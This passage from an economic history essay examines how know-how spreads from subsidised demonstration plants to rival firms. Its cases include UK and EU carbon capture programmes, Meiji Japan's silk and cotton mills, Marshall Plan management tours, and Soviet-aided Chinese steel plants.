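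Even the designers didn't know everything a rival would want to know. Both teams said they would have had to build and run the plants to find the largest savings. The government had paid for plans, so the 86 reports could contain only what the engineers knew at the planning stage.

British officials kept using the same kind of report in the smaller programmes that followed. Ipsos' *Evaluation of three Carbon Capture, Use and Storage (CCUS) Innovation Programmes* (2023) covers 26 projects funded between 2016 and 2021. In two of the three programmes, each project had to agree to publish its non-confidential results as Key Knowledge Deliverables. The third required a public final report and held annual workshops. Most of the sharing was due at the end of a project. The government published the first of the new Key Knowledge Deliverables in May 2022, about a year after the programmes closed.

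Seven projects produced 39 of these reports, totalling more than 3,000 pages. Ipsos interviewed people involved in the programmes in 2021 and again in 2023. Officials, academics and an expert panel thought the projects still hadn't shared enough, either with each other or with the public. One interviewee complained that the reports from the 2012 competition hadn't contained enough detail to help researchers and developers. People were more positive about the newer reports once they had come out. They said these gave a general idea of whether a technology worked and some guidance on implementing it, but only at a high level.

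Visits to the government's web page peaked at 554 in June 2022 and then fell to between 100 and 200 a month. Ipsos' summary says the reports were accessed hundreds of times a month, but the figures count page visits, and Ipsos couldn't tell whether visitors downloaded anything. The figures also don't show how many visitors worked for a rival. Ipsos couldn't assess whether anyone had applied what the reports contained.

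The interviews also suggest why the projects learned little from each other. Teams regarded projects in their own technology area as competitors and projects in other areas as less relevant. ZEP's rule that hosts should share detailed insights only with firms that don't compete with them would run into the same difficulty, since the firms with the most use for the information are often the competitors it excludes.

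Tata Chemicals, the only host to reach deployment in the programme for larger demonstrations, offered guided tours of its capture plant. Two officials praised the tours, but people from the project told Ipsos that they showed visitors the overall picture and avoided specifics that could give away a commercial advantage. Visitor numbers may therefore overstate how much the tours helped visiting engineers build plants of their own.

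The third programme, which funded international research projects, published much more. Universities and research institutes made up over half of the organisations it supported, and one project produced more than 80 papers. Academics build careers on publication, so a disclosure duty requires roughly what they would do anyway. Teams that hoped to sell a technology disclosed less. A programme can therefore publish a lot without obtaining much from firms that want to keep their knowledge private.

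### Paying before or after the plant runs

The EU funded CCS through two large programmes, which paid out at different stages of a project. The European Energy Programme for Recovery, launched in 2009 to help the economy out of recession, awarded €1 billion to six CCS projects. Its grants typically contributed to the costs of planning, development and construction. NER300 raised €2.1 billion for CCS and renewable energy together by selling emission allowances. It normally paid in yearly instalments after a plant had started operating, unless a member state asked for the money earlier and guaranteed it.

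Neither programme produced a commercial-scale CCS plant. By the end of 2017 the Commission had paid €424 million to the six projects in the recovery programme, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Demonstrating carbon capture and storage and innovative renewables at commercial scale* (2018). Four of the projects had ended early after the Commission or the companies terminated the grant agreement, and a fifth had ended unfinished. These five had received €258 million in total. The sixth, in Spain, received €166 million and completed some pilot facilities, but these were too small to count as a commercial demonstration and were little used.

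A government that pays before a plant is running can get little for its money, as the British project in the programme shows. The EU contributed €60 million to the project's carbon capture work, which the auditors found delivered no results. The project also spent €17 million on technology licences that later became worthless. Its sponsors never started building the power station that the capture equipment was meant for.

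NER300 avoided losses of that kind, because it would normally pay nothing for a plant that never opened. But a company that must build first and collect its money later carries most of the risk. The Commission had hoped to support eight CCS projects, and NER300 had delivered none. In the first round, the Commission rejected all the CCS projects that member states had confirmed, because it found that the confirmations didn't meet the legal requirements. The auditors concluded that the funding model hadn't effectively reduced the risk for demonstration projects.

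The timing of payment was only part of the problem. The auditors considered the low price of carbon after 2011 a key reason for the failure, since a company gains little by capturing carbon dioxide if it can pay almost nothing to emit it. Uncertain regulation also discouraged investors. Better disclosure terms wouldn't have saved these plants. The Global CCS Institute, which managed the European CCS Demonstration Network and so had an interest in promoting it, pointed out that the auditors had highlighted the network's role in sharing knowledge between projects. But the network had no commercial-scale European plant to learn from.

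### Enforcing a disclosure duty

Whoever decides what is proprietary largely decides what rivals learn. Under ZEP's proposal, a research institute could have requested detailed technical information and a central body could have helped screen the request, but the technology's owner would have made the final decision. In the second British competition, the government and each project agreed on what was proprietary. Under both arrangements, the host can call information proprietary merely because a rival would find it useful, and officials are poorly placed to disagree.

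ZEP wanted a neutral, publicly funded body to coordinate disclosure. Hosts would have recorded their own data, and the body would have checked it against common guidelines, raised any inconsistencies with the host and combined lessons from different projects. These checks would have caught a host that left a column blank, but they might have missed one that filled in every column and omitted the setting that made the process work.

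ZEP's proposal went further for underground storage. It called for an independent, non-commercial organisation to supervise what operators shared, and recognised that this organisation might need to see proprietary data under a confidentiality agreement. Supervision would have continued for 30 years after the operator handed over responsibility for the site. People who live above stored carbon dioxide want to know that it will stay there, and an inspector can reassure them without revealing the operator's methods to competitors.

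A similar inspector at a capture plant could compare the host's full records with the version it planned to publish and judge whether each omission protected a real secret. Hosts would probably mind an inspector less than a visiting competitor, though they would have to trust the inspector not to work for a competitor later.

Timing also matters, because a government can ask for the most disclosure while several firms still want its money. ZEP would have required all applicants to commit at the start to sharing data on the plant's main components. Shortlisted applicants would then have used their engineering studies to draw up a schedule of which data they would release, in what format and how often. The Commission could have asked for more before making its choice. But a firm at this stage has not yet run the plant and doesn't know which of its future discoveries will be valuable, so a cautious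 firm will word its promise loosely.

The firm that signs the grant agreement may not own the know-how. A power company might run the plant while an equipment maker owns the process inside it, and the power company can't disclose what its supplier never told it. ZEP proposed putting the disclosure duty in the contract of every supplier that contributed CCS technology, except those that sold only standard parts. A supplier that broke the terms would first have received a warning. The dispute could then have moved up the chain of contracts until the government reclaimed some of its money.

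Such a threat works only if the host would lose more by withholding the information than by disclosing it. Suppose a host has received 9 million of a 10 million grant and owes one last report, which would cost it 3 million in profit if rivals read it. It will give up the last million and keep the report private. To make publication the better choice, the government would have to hold back more than 3 million or be able to reclaim that much. But a small company may need that money to finish the plant, and holding it back could leave the company, like the firms NER300 funded, having to build first and be paid later. Reclaiming the money afterwards avoids this problem, but only works if the company still has it.

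A government can partly protect itself by paying for disclosures in stages. It could pay one instalment for the engineering design, another for a record of what went wrong during construction, and a regular sum for operating data. ZEP's proposal was partly similar, since hosts would have reported every year and immediately after major events. If a project then stopped, rivals would have what had been learned up to that point, except anything the host had kept back as proprietary. That can still be much less than they need. The 86 British reports, for example, contain no operating data from Peterhead or White Rose, because neither capture plant ever ran.

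## How know-how leaves the demonstration site

A funding contract can require a host to publish reports and admit visitors. Know-how also leaves with workers who change jobs and with equipment makers who also sell to the host's rivals. Japan drew on all four channels in the Meiji era (1868–1912), when its government opened model plants for silk reeling and cotton spinning. By 1879 hundreds of private silk mills were using some of the methods shown at the government's mill in Tomioka. But the cotton industry hardly grew until the government gave up its mills, and spinners began copying a private company instead.

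### What visitors can take away

Chen Qiyuan, a poor schoolteacher from Guangdong in southern China, went abroad to trade and came across French-style silk mills in Vietnam. Ma's *Between Cottage and Factory* describes how Chen used his own body to measure the machines, often in secret. In 1874 he opened a mill in his home county. He had replaced most of the iron with wood, bamboo and china, so his machines cost about a fifth as much as those in Shanghai, and the mill reportedly made a profit in its first year.

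A visitor can learn a plant's layout, the order of the steps and the rough size of the machines, and can see that the process works. But he may miss a part inside a machine, and he can't tell from one site whether its owner chose good equipment. Chen's drawings lacked the cogwheels that kept European reels turning steadily. He also copied a French device for twisting the thread that was already rather dated, and Guangdong's mills were still using it in the twentieth century. Ma thinks the machines in Vietnam that Chen copied may themselves have been copies of earlier ones in Bengal.

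A host can restrict visits fairly easily by turning competitors away or keeping everybody out of the room that matters, though Chen's example suggests that a brief look is enough for a determined visitor. Chen was keen to spread the method and claimed to have received more than a thousand visitors in three years. By 1881 his county and a neighbouring one had 17 silk factories with over 4,000 reeling basins.

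A visitor also needs someone at home who can build a working machine from a sketch. Chen found a craftsman in Guangzhou who could build and install the boiler. Most sightseers don't plan to copy what they see. When Osaka Spinning, a private cotton company, opened its mill for three days, about 50,000 people came to see it lit by electricity at night (Braguinsky and Hounshell, 2014, *Spinning Tales About Japanese Cotton Spinning*), but few of them are likely to have taken up cotton spinning afterwards.

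### What a book leaves out

Written reports can give dimensions, settings and output figures to people who never visit the site. The host has more control over reports than over any other channel because it chooses every word, as readers of the British carbon capture reports discovered. However, it can't withdraw the information once a report is published.

To learn from a technical document, readers must already know a good deal, including the language it is written in. Masatatsu Ishikawa, who advised the Japanese government on cotton spinning, had studied Dutch and apparently couldn't read English. *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth* (Braguinsky, 2015) reports that one English technical document he needed took a year to translate. In 1885 managers of struggling mills asked the government to translate English spinning manuals, but it never did. The cotton spinners' trade association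 eventually serialised a translation of one in its monthly bulletin, which began after the spinners took over the association from the government in 1888. According to *The Role of Cotton Spinning Books* (Tamagawa, 2002), that translation became the first cotton-spinning book in Japanese.

The bulletin also printed each mill's monthly output, wages and number of working spindles. A manager could learn from it that another mill was getting more yarn from the same number of spindles, but he would have to find out why elsewhere.

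After the First World War, American dye makers had full access to the descriptions in German patents but still couldn't match the German firms. Braguinsky, who takes the case from a history of the chemical company Du Pont, says the gap closed only when Du Pont hired away leading German chemical engineers.

### Tomioka's trainees

Silk reeling was especially hard to learn from written instructions. The worker softened cocoons in hot water, found the loose ends of the filaments, joined four or five into a thread and fed it onto a turning reel. Whenever a cocoon ran out, she had to add a new filament while the reel was moving, without breaking the thread, which no machine in France or Japan could do.

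Japanese reelers turned the reel by hand, and their thread came out uneven. European weavers would use it only for the weft, the threads that run across the cloth. In the French system, steam turned the reel, so the worker had both hands free for the filaments, and a central boiler kept all the basins hot.

In 1870 the government hired a Frenchman, Paul Brunat, to build a mill of this kind at Tomioka, north-west of Tokyo. It opened in 1872 with 17 buildings and 300 reeling basins, and cost 198,572 yen, according to Nakamura and Molteni's *Silk-reeling Technology and Female Labour* (1994). Brunat brought 11 French staff, including four women to supervise the reeling.

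At first, few people wanted to learn from the foreign instructors at the Tomioka mill. A rumour spread that the foreigners drank blood, which was actually red wine, and the first call for workers drew only 50 or 60 applicants. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry for land and transport, the mill's director, Odaka Atsutada, hired his own daughter and persuaded the other officials on the project to send theirs. By February 1873 the mill had 404 women workers. They were there to learn the whole process and take it home after two or three years, so more than 404 must have trained at Tomioka before the government sold it.

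Wada Hide, a samurai's daughter from Nagano who kept a diary, was one of the workers at the Tomioka mill. In July 1874 she and 15 others from Tomioka joined Rokkusha, a new private mill with 50 basins in the town of Matsushiro, where they taught the other workers.

Trained workers bring a firm the tacit knowledge that it doesn't get from visits and reports. They can also watch beginners and correct their mistakes, so the firm needs less absorptive capacity than it would to learn from a manual. But trained workers usually know only their own jobs. The Tomioka silk mill reduced this problem by training women in every stage of production, though this didn't teach them to design equipment such as boilers.

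Hosts find it hardest to stop know-how from leaving with trained workers, though they can pay workers to stay or make them sign a contract. The Japanese government, which owned the Tomioka silk mill, wanted the women it trained there to leave and teach elsewhere. A private mill that did the same would have spent two or three years training instructors for its rivals.

A receiving firm can lose its instructors too, but the loss does less harm once they have trained other workers. In 1861 a British-run silk mill in Shanghai recruited four French reelers on five-year contracts, and within two years all four had run off with French soldiers. By then the mill had reasonably skilled Chinese reelers, who produced silk of nearly European quality.

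### Cheaper copies of an expensive mill

Wada thought the difference between Tomioka and Rokkusha was like that between heaven and earth. "Copper, iron, and brass had become wood", she wrote, though she was impressed that the founders had got steam to work at all. A sailor had designed the boiler, a maker of copper pots had built it, a gunsmith had made the pipes, and a maker of spear shafts had cut the wooden gears. Hayashi (1990), in *Technology for the Textile Industry*, puts the initial investment at 300 yen, which seems very low for a mill of that size.

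Crowds came to Rokkusha to see how to set up a similar mill in their own towns, and many thought even its crude machines needlessly luxurious. Rokkusha, a copy of Tomioka, had become a demonstration site itself, and it was probably more useful than Tomioka to a farmer with little capital.

Nine small silk producers went further in 1875 when they founded Nakayamasha, a mill in the Suwa district of Nagano. They combined French machinery with Italian designs that had reached Suwa from a private mill in Tokyo. The table shows what they changed and kept.

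| | Tomioka (1872) | Nakayamasha (1875) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of basins | 300 | 100 |
| Buildings | Brick | Wood |
| Power for the reels | Steam | Water |
| Heat for the basins | Steam boiler | Steam boiler |
| Reeling machines | Metal | Wood |
| Material and shape of basins | Metal, round | Ceramic, semicircular |
| Twisting device | Copper and zinc | Wood, part French and part Italian |

Some of the cheap substitutes were better than the originals. The ceramic basins, for example, didn't dull the silk as metal ones did. The new twisting device was easy to use and broke fewer threads, but it didn't bind the filaments tightly, and a better design didn't appear until 1896. Despite this weakness, Nakayamasha's arrangement spread widely.

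The number of mills that copied Tomioka depends on what counts as a copy. MLIT counts 26 factories built on the Tomioka model between 1873 and 1879. In 1879 Japan had 655 silk-reeling mills with more than ten workers, 358 of them in Nagano, but many of these drew as much on Italian machinery as on French. Ma thinks that Japan followed the cheaper Italian-style mills rather than Tomioka, while Nakamura and Molteni credit both. These counts cannot show how many mills would have opened without Tomioka.

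Tomioka's influence is clearest in skills and methods. Reelers throughout Japan quickly adopted Brunat's way of killing the chrysalis inside the cocoon with steam instead of sunlight. Central boilers also changed how work was organised by bringing reelers into one building to share the heat. Most mills remained small, so groups of 10 to 20 mills formed cooperatives that checked each other's thread and sold it under one label. By the late 1880s, most cooperatives had a shared plant that rewound members' silk to make it more uniform. Tomioka had also rewound its silk, an adaptation for Japan, since European mills reeled it straight onto a large frame.

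Hardly anybody copied the brick buildings or the iron machinery. Spare parts and repairs were extremely expensive, and Japanese cocoons were rarely good enough for the machines. Even in Gunma, Tomioka's prefecture, cooperatives of households with improved hand-operated reels became more important than steam-heated mills. By Ma's figures, about 60% of the silk Japan exported in the 1880s was still hand-reeled, falling to about 30% in the 1890s.

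Ma calls Tomioka a financial failure and says that the government sold it in the 1880s for less than it had invested. The ministry dates the sale to 1893. The only price available, 121,460 yen paid by the trading house Mitsui that September, comes from a weak source, the online encyclopaedia Knowledge (XXG). If that figure is right, the government got back about 77,000 yen less than it had spent on construction, before allowing for inflation or the mill's operating losses. A private host in this position would have gone bankrupt, but the women had already taken the know-how elsewhere.

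### Machine makers with many customers

An equipment maker learns from its customers and builds some of their know-how into the machines it sells to the next one. In cotton spinning, the main such maker was Platt Brothers of Oldham, near Manchester. The banker Eiichi Shibusawa, who founded Osaka Spinning, had paid for the young Takeo Yamanobe to take engineering classes in England and work in a Lancashire mill. Yamanobe spent less than a year at the mill, but he met Platt's engineers and got them to adapt their machines to the short fibres of Japanese cotton. Platt also sent an experienced engineer, William Nield, to direct the installation. One of Nield's young Japanese assistants later recalled that no earlier mill in Japan had been properly assembled.

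The host can do little to stop its suppliers from spreading know-how to other firms. It can make its own special parts or pay a supplier for exclusive rights, but without such an arrangement the supplier wants to sell to everybody. The craftsman who built Chen's boiler in Guangdong later became a main supplier of reeling machines in the area. By 1909 Platt had supplied about 87% of Japan's spindles, and mills were training their workers from translations of Platt's catalogues and instructions.

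A buyer can use a machine without understanding every detail of its design, but he still has to know what he needs. Ishikawa chose another British manufacturer, William Higgins and Sons, whose rollers suited longer American cotton. The government bought these machines for all the mills it supported, so they all had the same unsuitable rollers.

Even a good supplier can't foresee everything a mill will need. When Osaka Spinning set out to try Indian cotton in about 1889, the cotton arrived in bales, and the mill had no machine to open them. British makers usually left that machine out of orders for Japan, because Japanese and Chinese cotton didn't come in bales. Yamanobe had to work out what was missing and order it before the trial could begin.

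### Why the government's cotton mills were poor models

The government began promoting cotton spinning in earnest in 1878. It had bought one model mill and built another, and it sold British machinery to private owners on easy terms. It planned around 250 mills of 2,000 spindles each in the cotton-growing districts, but only about 20 opened.

The mills were too small to cover their costs. Many ran on water power, but rice farmers had first claim on the water in summer, and it ran short in winter. The owners had to use local cotton, although a government engineer told them in 1884 that its fibres were too short and uneven for the machines. Poorly installed machines vibrated and spoiled the yarn. At the Mie mill, machines from different makers ran at speeds that didn't match. The government kept postponing loan repayments, so managers were under little pressure to solve these problems.

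Tomioka was far too lavish for most private owners, but it worked, so they could replace its expensive parts one at a time and see what happened. The cotton mills were cheap enough to copy, but nobody had first shown that their design could work, so a copier could not tell which parts to keep. Tomioka also had French instructors, while the government decided that Ishikawa and his team could set up its second model cotton mill, at Aichi, without foreign advisers.

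Ishikawa had no training in engineering. Braguinsky used monthly figures from 1883 to 1886 to compare the government-aided mills that Ishikawa or his associates guided with those that took advice elsewhere. Ishikawa's mills produced about 25% less yarn for each day a spindle ran and about 10% less for each day's work. The mills in the two groups were about the same size, so scale can't explain the difference. Water was the main source of power in almost 70% of the observations from Ishikawa's mills and in less than 25% of the others. People can spread bad know-how as effectively as good, and a government that appoints one adviser for a whole industry is particularly at risk of doing so.

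Osaka Spinning raised money from 95 shareholders, declined government support, and opened in 1883 with 10,500 spindles and a steam engine. It quickly became the industry's only profitable company. By 1886, when the government withdrew from cotton spinning, the company was making more than 46% of the yarn spun in Japan. A year later its workers produced about twice as much per hour as those at other mills.

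Braguinsky's conclusion that the government's mills contributed almost nothing to this success seems a little too harsh. A bad demonstration can still be useful to visitors who know enough to see what's wrong with it. Before Osaka Spinning's mill went up, Yamanobe sent three men to Aichi, where the government was still building, to learn how to assemble the machinery. According to Hayashi, the engineers who installed Osaka Spinning's machines had also thoroughly studied the government mills' errors.

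### How quickly did cotton mills copy each other?

Japan's cotton yarn output almost tripled in 1889 and grew more than tenfold over the next decade. In *A Tale of Japanese Technological Diffusion in the Meiji Period* (1974), Gary Saxonhouse argued that the best methods spread extraordinarily fast because mills shared what they knew. The trade association circulated technical information, established mills trained newcomers' staff, and a small group of engineers advised several firms. In his account, every later mill imitated Osaka Spinning.

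Saxonhouse used the association's monthly figures on each mill's inputs and output to test the hypothesis that mills throughout the industry followed much the same practices. He couldn't reject it, and he took this as support for rapid diffusion. Braguinsky and Hounshell object that the result doesn't justify this conclusion, since a test can fail to find differences that exist.

Their data also go back to 1883, whereas Saxonhouse's seem to have started in July 1889, when the boom was already under way. The association had existed since 1882 and spent its first six years under government control, promoting the model mills. For nearly six years after Osaka Spinning opened, no new private mill came fully into operation. So neither an association nor a successful example was enough to spread good methods.

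Braguinsky and Hounshell followed the 20 mills that the government had owned or supported. By 1889 ten relied on steam alone and nine had at least some ring frames, a newer type of spinning machine, but only four had more than 10,000 spindles, which Osaka Spinning's experience suggested was the smallest efficient size. By 1897 five of the 20 had closed, and most of the rest still used much the same old technology. All of them could have learned about the better methods through the association.

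The growth came mostly from new firms. Sixty-two mills started up between 1887 and 1896. From 1895 to 1897, firms that had entered since 1890 were about 9% more productive than older ones, after allowing for how much machinery and labour each used. They had bought newer machines, whose spindles turned about 4% faster on average. Much of the apparent learning between firms was therefore new owners buying the latest equipment while old mills stagnated.

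Both accounts fit part of what happened when the industry switched to Indian cotton. In 1889 the association sent a mission to India, largely at Osaka Spinning's expense. Osaka Spinning tested the cotton in its mill, and the association then distributed samples to every firm. Within three years Indian cotton made up almost half of what the mills used. But Braguinsky found that in 1893 the share of Indian and American cotton was more than twice as high at firms guided by college-educated engineers as at others. Even with the samples, mills had to work out how to blend different cottons, and engineers were better at that. The best mills may also have attracted the best engineers, so the difference may not be due entirely to training.

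By 1898, firms with and without college-educated engineers were equally productive, which supports Saxonhouse's view that the industry ended up with broadly uniform methods. But the firms with these engineers were more than two and a half times as large as the others and more likely to export.

Japan's cotton mills had little reason to hide their methods from each other while imports dominated the market, which broadly fits Bessen and Nuvolari's model. In 1888 imports still made up over 80% of the yarn Japan used. But the mills competed hard for cotton and customers, and Braguinsky and Hounshell argue that this competition drove out the bad mills.

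They also stress the transfer of machinery and skilled people from failing firms to better ones. In 1885, for example, a leading shareholder in Osaka Spinning bought the Dōjima mill, and Yamanobe supervised it. By 1889 it was one of the four old mills with more than 10,000 spindles. But Dōjima got a new owner and an experienced engineer at about the same time, so the case also fits Saxonhouse's explanation. Most of the growth in the 1890s came from new mills, so takeovers probably explain less of the boom than of the consolidation in the early 1900s.

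The government helped the cotton industry more through its Imperial College of Engineering than through its model mills. Braguinsky names 12 formally trained engineers who guided spinning firms in this period, and eight of them had graduated from the college.

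## Measured effects on rival firms

Tomioka's contribution to Japan's silk industry is hard to measure. Economists have been better able to measure the effects of three programmes from the 1940s and 1950s, in which chance events largely decided which firms received help. The firms that received know-how did better for at least ten years than similar firms that did not. In two of the programmes, their suppliers and customers also improved, but there is little sign that other firms in the same industry learned much.

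### Learning from a host while losing sales to it

Governments tend to choose hosts that are already doing well, often in growing industries. Rivals in those industries may grow too, whether or not they learn anything, and a careless researcher will attribute that growth to the demonstration. Letting firms apply for a place doesn't solve this, because better-run firms are often keener to apply, so participants may differ from other firms before the programme starts.

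A rival can both gain and lose sales from the same demonstration. In an invented example, suppose a rival sells 100 units a year. What it learns from the host would add 6, but the host has improved too and takes 6 away. The rival still sells 100, so a researcher who looks only at sales will conclude that it learned nothing. If the host takes 10 instead, the rival sells 96 and the demonstration looks harmful, although the rival would have sold only 90 without the lesson.

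Productivity figures can be misleading in the same way. Balance sheets record output in money, so researchers often have to measure it by its value. If the host's expansion pushes the price down by 5%, the rival earns 5% less for the same goods, and its measured productivity falls even though its workers make as much as before.

To isolate learning, a researcher can compare the nearby rival with a firm that sells in the same national market but is too far from the host to learn from it. In the first example, the distant firm also loses 6 in sales and ends up at 94. The nearby rival sells 100, so what it learned was worth 6. This comparison fails if the host takes more customers from its neighbours than from distant firms.

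Researchers can also look for changes that lost sales couldn't cause, such as a rival adopting the exact routine the host was taught. Suppliers and customers are useful for comparison because they can learn from the host without competing with it. But they may also do better because the host is buying or selling more.

### Italian managers in American factories

Between 1952 and 1958 the US government paid for European managers to tour American factories, as part of the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Western Europe. *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023) describes groups of 15 to 20 managers from one narrow industry who travelled for four to six weeks and typically spent three days a week visiting plants. Each group then wrote a technical report with blueprints, photographs and figures on output and machine downtime. The hosts showed their current methods but did not always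 show their latest developments.

The visitors were hardly rivals of their hosts. The 2,638 American firms that hosted Italians had 138 employees on average, while the Italian firms had 53 and were much less productive. The organisers chose plants of a size that a European firm might reach in ten years. A host probably expected to lose few customers to a small Italian manufacturer that might catch up a decade later, so it would not have needed a large payment to accept visitors.

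In 1951, Italian manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees in five regions could apply to send managers to America, to buy American machines with a subsidised loan, or to do both. Of 6,065 eligible firms, 3,624 applied, and reviewers turned down fewer than 1% of applicants. That December the US government cut the budget, mainly because of the Korean War, and continued the programme in only one province per region.

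Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, used this cut to compare applicants in the five chosen provinces with applicants elsewhere that had asked for the same help. The two groups were very similar beforehand. Her Microeconomic Insights article, *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*, reports that firms which sent managers were 15% more productive than the excluded applicants within a year and 49.3% more productive after 15 years. By then, 90% of them had survived, compared with 68% of the excluded firms.

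Firms that only bought machines improved for about ten years and then stopped improving. More than 90% of the firms with management training adopted American practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and tracking orders, within three years and were still using them 15 years later.

### Why the excluded Italian firms didn't catch up

The productivity gap between participants and excluded applicants was still growing after 15 years, whereas it would have shrunk if the excluded firms had copied the participants. Participants may have widened the gap by taking customers from the excluded firms, but this probably explains little of it, because only 532 firms sent managers and they sold in a market with thousands of other manufacturers.

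Giorcelli (2016), an earlier draft of the paper under the same title, also examined firms that had never applied. Those in the five chosen provinces were no more likely to survive, and no larger or more productive, than those in the excluded areas. Among firms in the same industry as a participant, those close to it had slightly lower sales and productivity, but the difference was not statistically significant.

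Giorcelli thought this was probably because most of these firms sold their goods all over Italy. If so, participants took sales from nearby and distant firms about equally, and any difference between the two groups should mainly reflect learning. Nearby firms did no better than distant ones, so they seem to have learned little from the participants. The comparison would miss know-how that spread equally across the country, perhaps through trade journals. But such know-how should also have helped the excluded applicants, who kept falling behind.

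In her summary for Microeconomic Insights, Giorcelli calls the spillovers "extremely limited" and suggests several reasons. Excluded firms may not have known what the participants had changed, or they may have attributed the participants' success to something else, such as contacts made in America. This is more plausible for firms that never applied than for the excluded applicants, who presumably thought the training worth having.

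Excluded firms may also have known about the practices but been unable to introduce them. American experts visited participants for three years after the trips to check on progress and give advice, but excluded firms had no such help. Participants had no reason to advise the excluded firms, which were potential competitors.

The last reason is that few of the Italian managers who had gone to America changed firms, and 88% were still at the same one fifteen years later. In Japan, trained workers had carried Tomioka's methods to other silk mills. Giorcelli's figures can't show how much more would have spread in Italy if more managers had left.

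The Italian programme was a pilot that the US government planned to extend to the whole country but never did. It paid to bring know-how into selected firms, which had nothing to gain by teaching their neighbours. The result is therefore a reasonable guide to what spreads when nobody pays firms to pass on what they learn. It doesn't show what would have happened if the programme had also paid and required participants to share their know-how.

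It is also hard to tell whether the American hosts lost anything. Giorcelli compared them with the Italian firms that visited them and found that the Italians' productivity grew on average 7.8% faster in the ten years after the programme began. She treats this as a correlation because the hosts were not chosen at random. It also doesn't measure what the hosts lost by sharing their practices, since the Italians could have caught up without taking customers from them. To measure that loss, she would have needed to compare the hosts with similar American firms that had no visitors.

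### Suppliers, customers and neighbours of American war contractors

The Italians learned methods from an American wartime programme called Training Within Industry. Between 1940 and 1945, its instructors taught three standard courses to supervisors at war contractors' plants for free. Job Instructions covered set procedures, safety and machine maintenance; Job Relations covered managing and motivating workers; and Job Methods covered improving the production process.

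The instructors went to the firms, so this wasn't strictly a demonstration. But the trained firms then used the methods in their ordinary work, where suppliers, customers and neighbours could notice them.

The programme never had enough instructors. Each could teach only one course and work in only one small district, so the courses a firm received depended largely on who was available. Of the 11,575 firms that applied, 6,056 received at least one course and the rest received none. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) compares the two groups, which were statistically similar before the programme. Trained firms' sales were 5.3% higher than untrained applicants' within a year and 16% higher after ten years. Their productivity lead grew from 6% to 27%.

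Bianchi and Giorcelli also traced 1,816 suppliers and customers of the applicants. When a firm received training, its suppliers and customers became more productive too, although their sales didn't rise. Those whose trading partner had taken the Job Relations course had fewer strikes and were more likely to spend money on training their own workers. Those whose partner had taken Job Methods held less stock, introduced more product lines and were more likely to spend money on marketing.

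This match between the courses customers took and the changes at their suppliers is strong evidence of learning. Steadier orders from a thriving customer could also make a supplier look more productive, but they are unlikely to explain why strikes fell only when the customer had taken the course on managing workers. Most of the effects were smaller than those on the trained firms.

The Job Instructions course didn't spread at all. Bianchi and Giorcelli suggest that managers from different firms had less reason to discuss the basic tasks it covered. It also covered safety more than the other courses did, so a practice can be useful and fairly easy to teach without managers discussing it with other firms.

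Trained firms also began choosing better trading partners. Their new suppliers and customers were already larger and more productive the year before the relationship began, which could make them seem to have learned more than they did. But firms that had traded with a trained firm before its training also changed their practices, so better choices of partner can't fully explain the changes. In a more recent US survey, cited by Bianchi and Giorcelli, 76% of respondents named suppliers and customers as a source of new management ideas.

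The evidence on competitors is much weaker. Another 13,818 war contractors could have applied for the training but didn't. Bianchi and Giorcelli divided the country into 52 areas and tested whether these firms did better or worse when more trained firms were nearby. The firms did neither, and they were no more likely to adopt the practices.

Nearby firms aren't necessarily rivals. A shipyard's neighbour might make uniforms, and its main competitor might be on the opposite coast. The result on sales is also hard to interpret because the economy was growing quickly after the war, so trained firms could have gained market share without taking existing customers from other firms. The result on practices is more informative, since a firm that lost sales could still copy how its neighbour managed its stock.

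The methods would probably have suited the firms that didn't apply. These firms were on average smaller and less productive than the applicants, so Bianchi and Giorcelli repeated the analysis on 2,223 applicants that resembled them. Training raised sales and productivity by about as much in this group as among applicants in general. Because they had been willing to apply, these applicants may have learned more from the training than non-applicants would have, but the result makes it less likely that non-applicants ignored the methods because they had nothing to gain.

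Firms that had not applied to the programme could buy its printed materials after the war, but there is no evidence that they tried to use the methods. Bianchi and Giorcelli suggest that business was so good that managers saw training as a nuisance, and that the manuals were less useful without instructors or follow-up visits. Meanwhile, a private foundation took the courses to 27 countries, including Japan, where they influenced Toyota.

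The American case also casts some doubt on the idea that know-how stayed within Italian firms mainly because their managers stayed. The share of top executives who left a trained American firm in the years after the programme ranged from 4% to 73%, yet nearby firms that hadn't applied didn't change. Some of those executives may have retired or moved far away. The firms they left kept most of the benefit, probably because those firms continued training new managers in the same methods.

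In a comment on *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced its main findings and got similar results with different samples and statistical methods. Because they used the same data, their check makes the calculations more trustworthy but adds no information about which firms competed with each other.

### Chinese steel plants with the same furnaces

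In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects. They included 304 steel plants copied from 14 Soviet ones. Each plant was supposed to receive Soviet machinery, and then Soviet experts to train its engineers, supervisors and technicians for about three years. But fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment, and many experts had to wait for their translators to learn Chinese. In July 1960, after a political quarrel, the Soviet government suddenly withdrew all its experts and stopped deliveries.

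Of the steel plants, 98 had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery and 115 had received neither. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) describes three Chinese plants that were meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou and Tangshan both got their furnaces, but the experts who helped Baotou had to go home before they reached Tangshan. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, which continued to use old Chinese equipment. A foreign specialist who visited in the early 1960s found high-quality steel at Baotou, but at Tangshan he saw workers copying Soviet designs without thinking and producing enormous amounts of scrap.

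Giorcelli and Li followed the plants for four decades. Seven years after the machinery arrived, plants that had received only machinery made 12% more steel than plants without any Soviet help. This lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. The gain from training grew over time, with trained plants making 7.9% more steel than machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40.

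Soviet experts had taught workers at the trained plants to take regular samples of hot metal, which cut the time to determine its composition from 50 minutes to two. The workers could then correct mistakes while making the steel instead of finding them at the end. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance, and later developed a newer steelmaking process themselves and replaced the Soviet equipment when it became obsolete.

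Chinese official statistics from this period are often unreliable, and managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that others in the industry had checked, and measured output in tons. They also found that downstream firms rejected fewer products from the trained plants, a result that managers could not have produced by inflating their own output figures.

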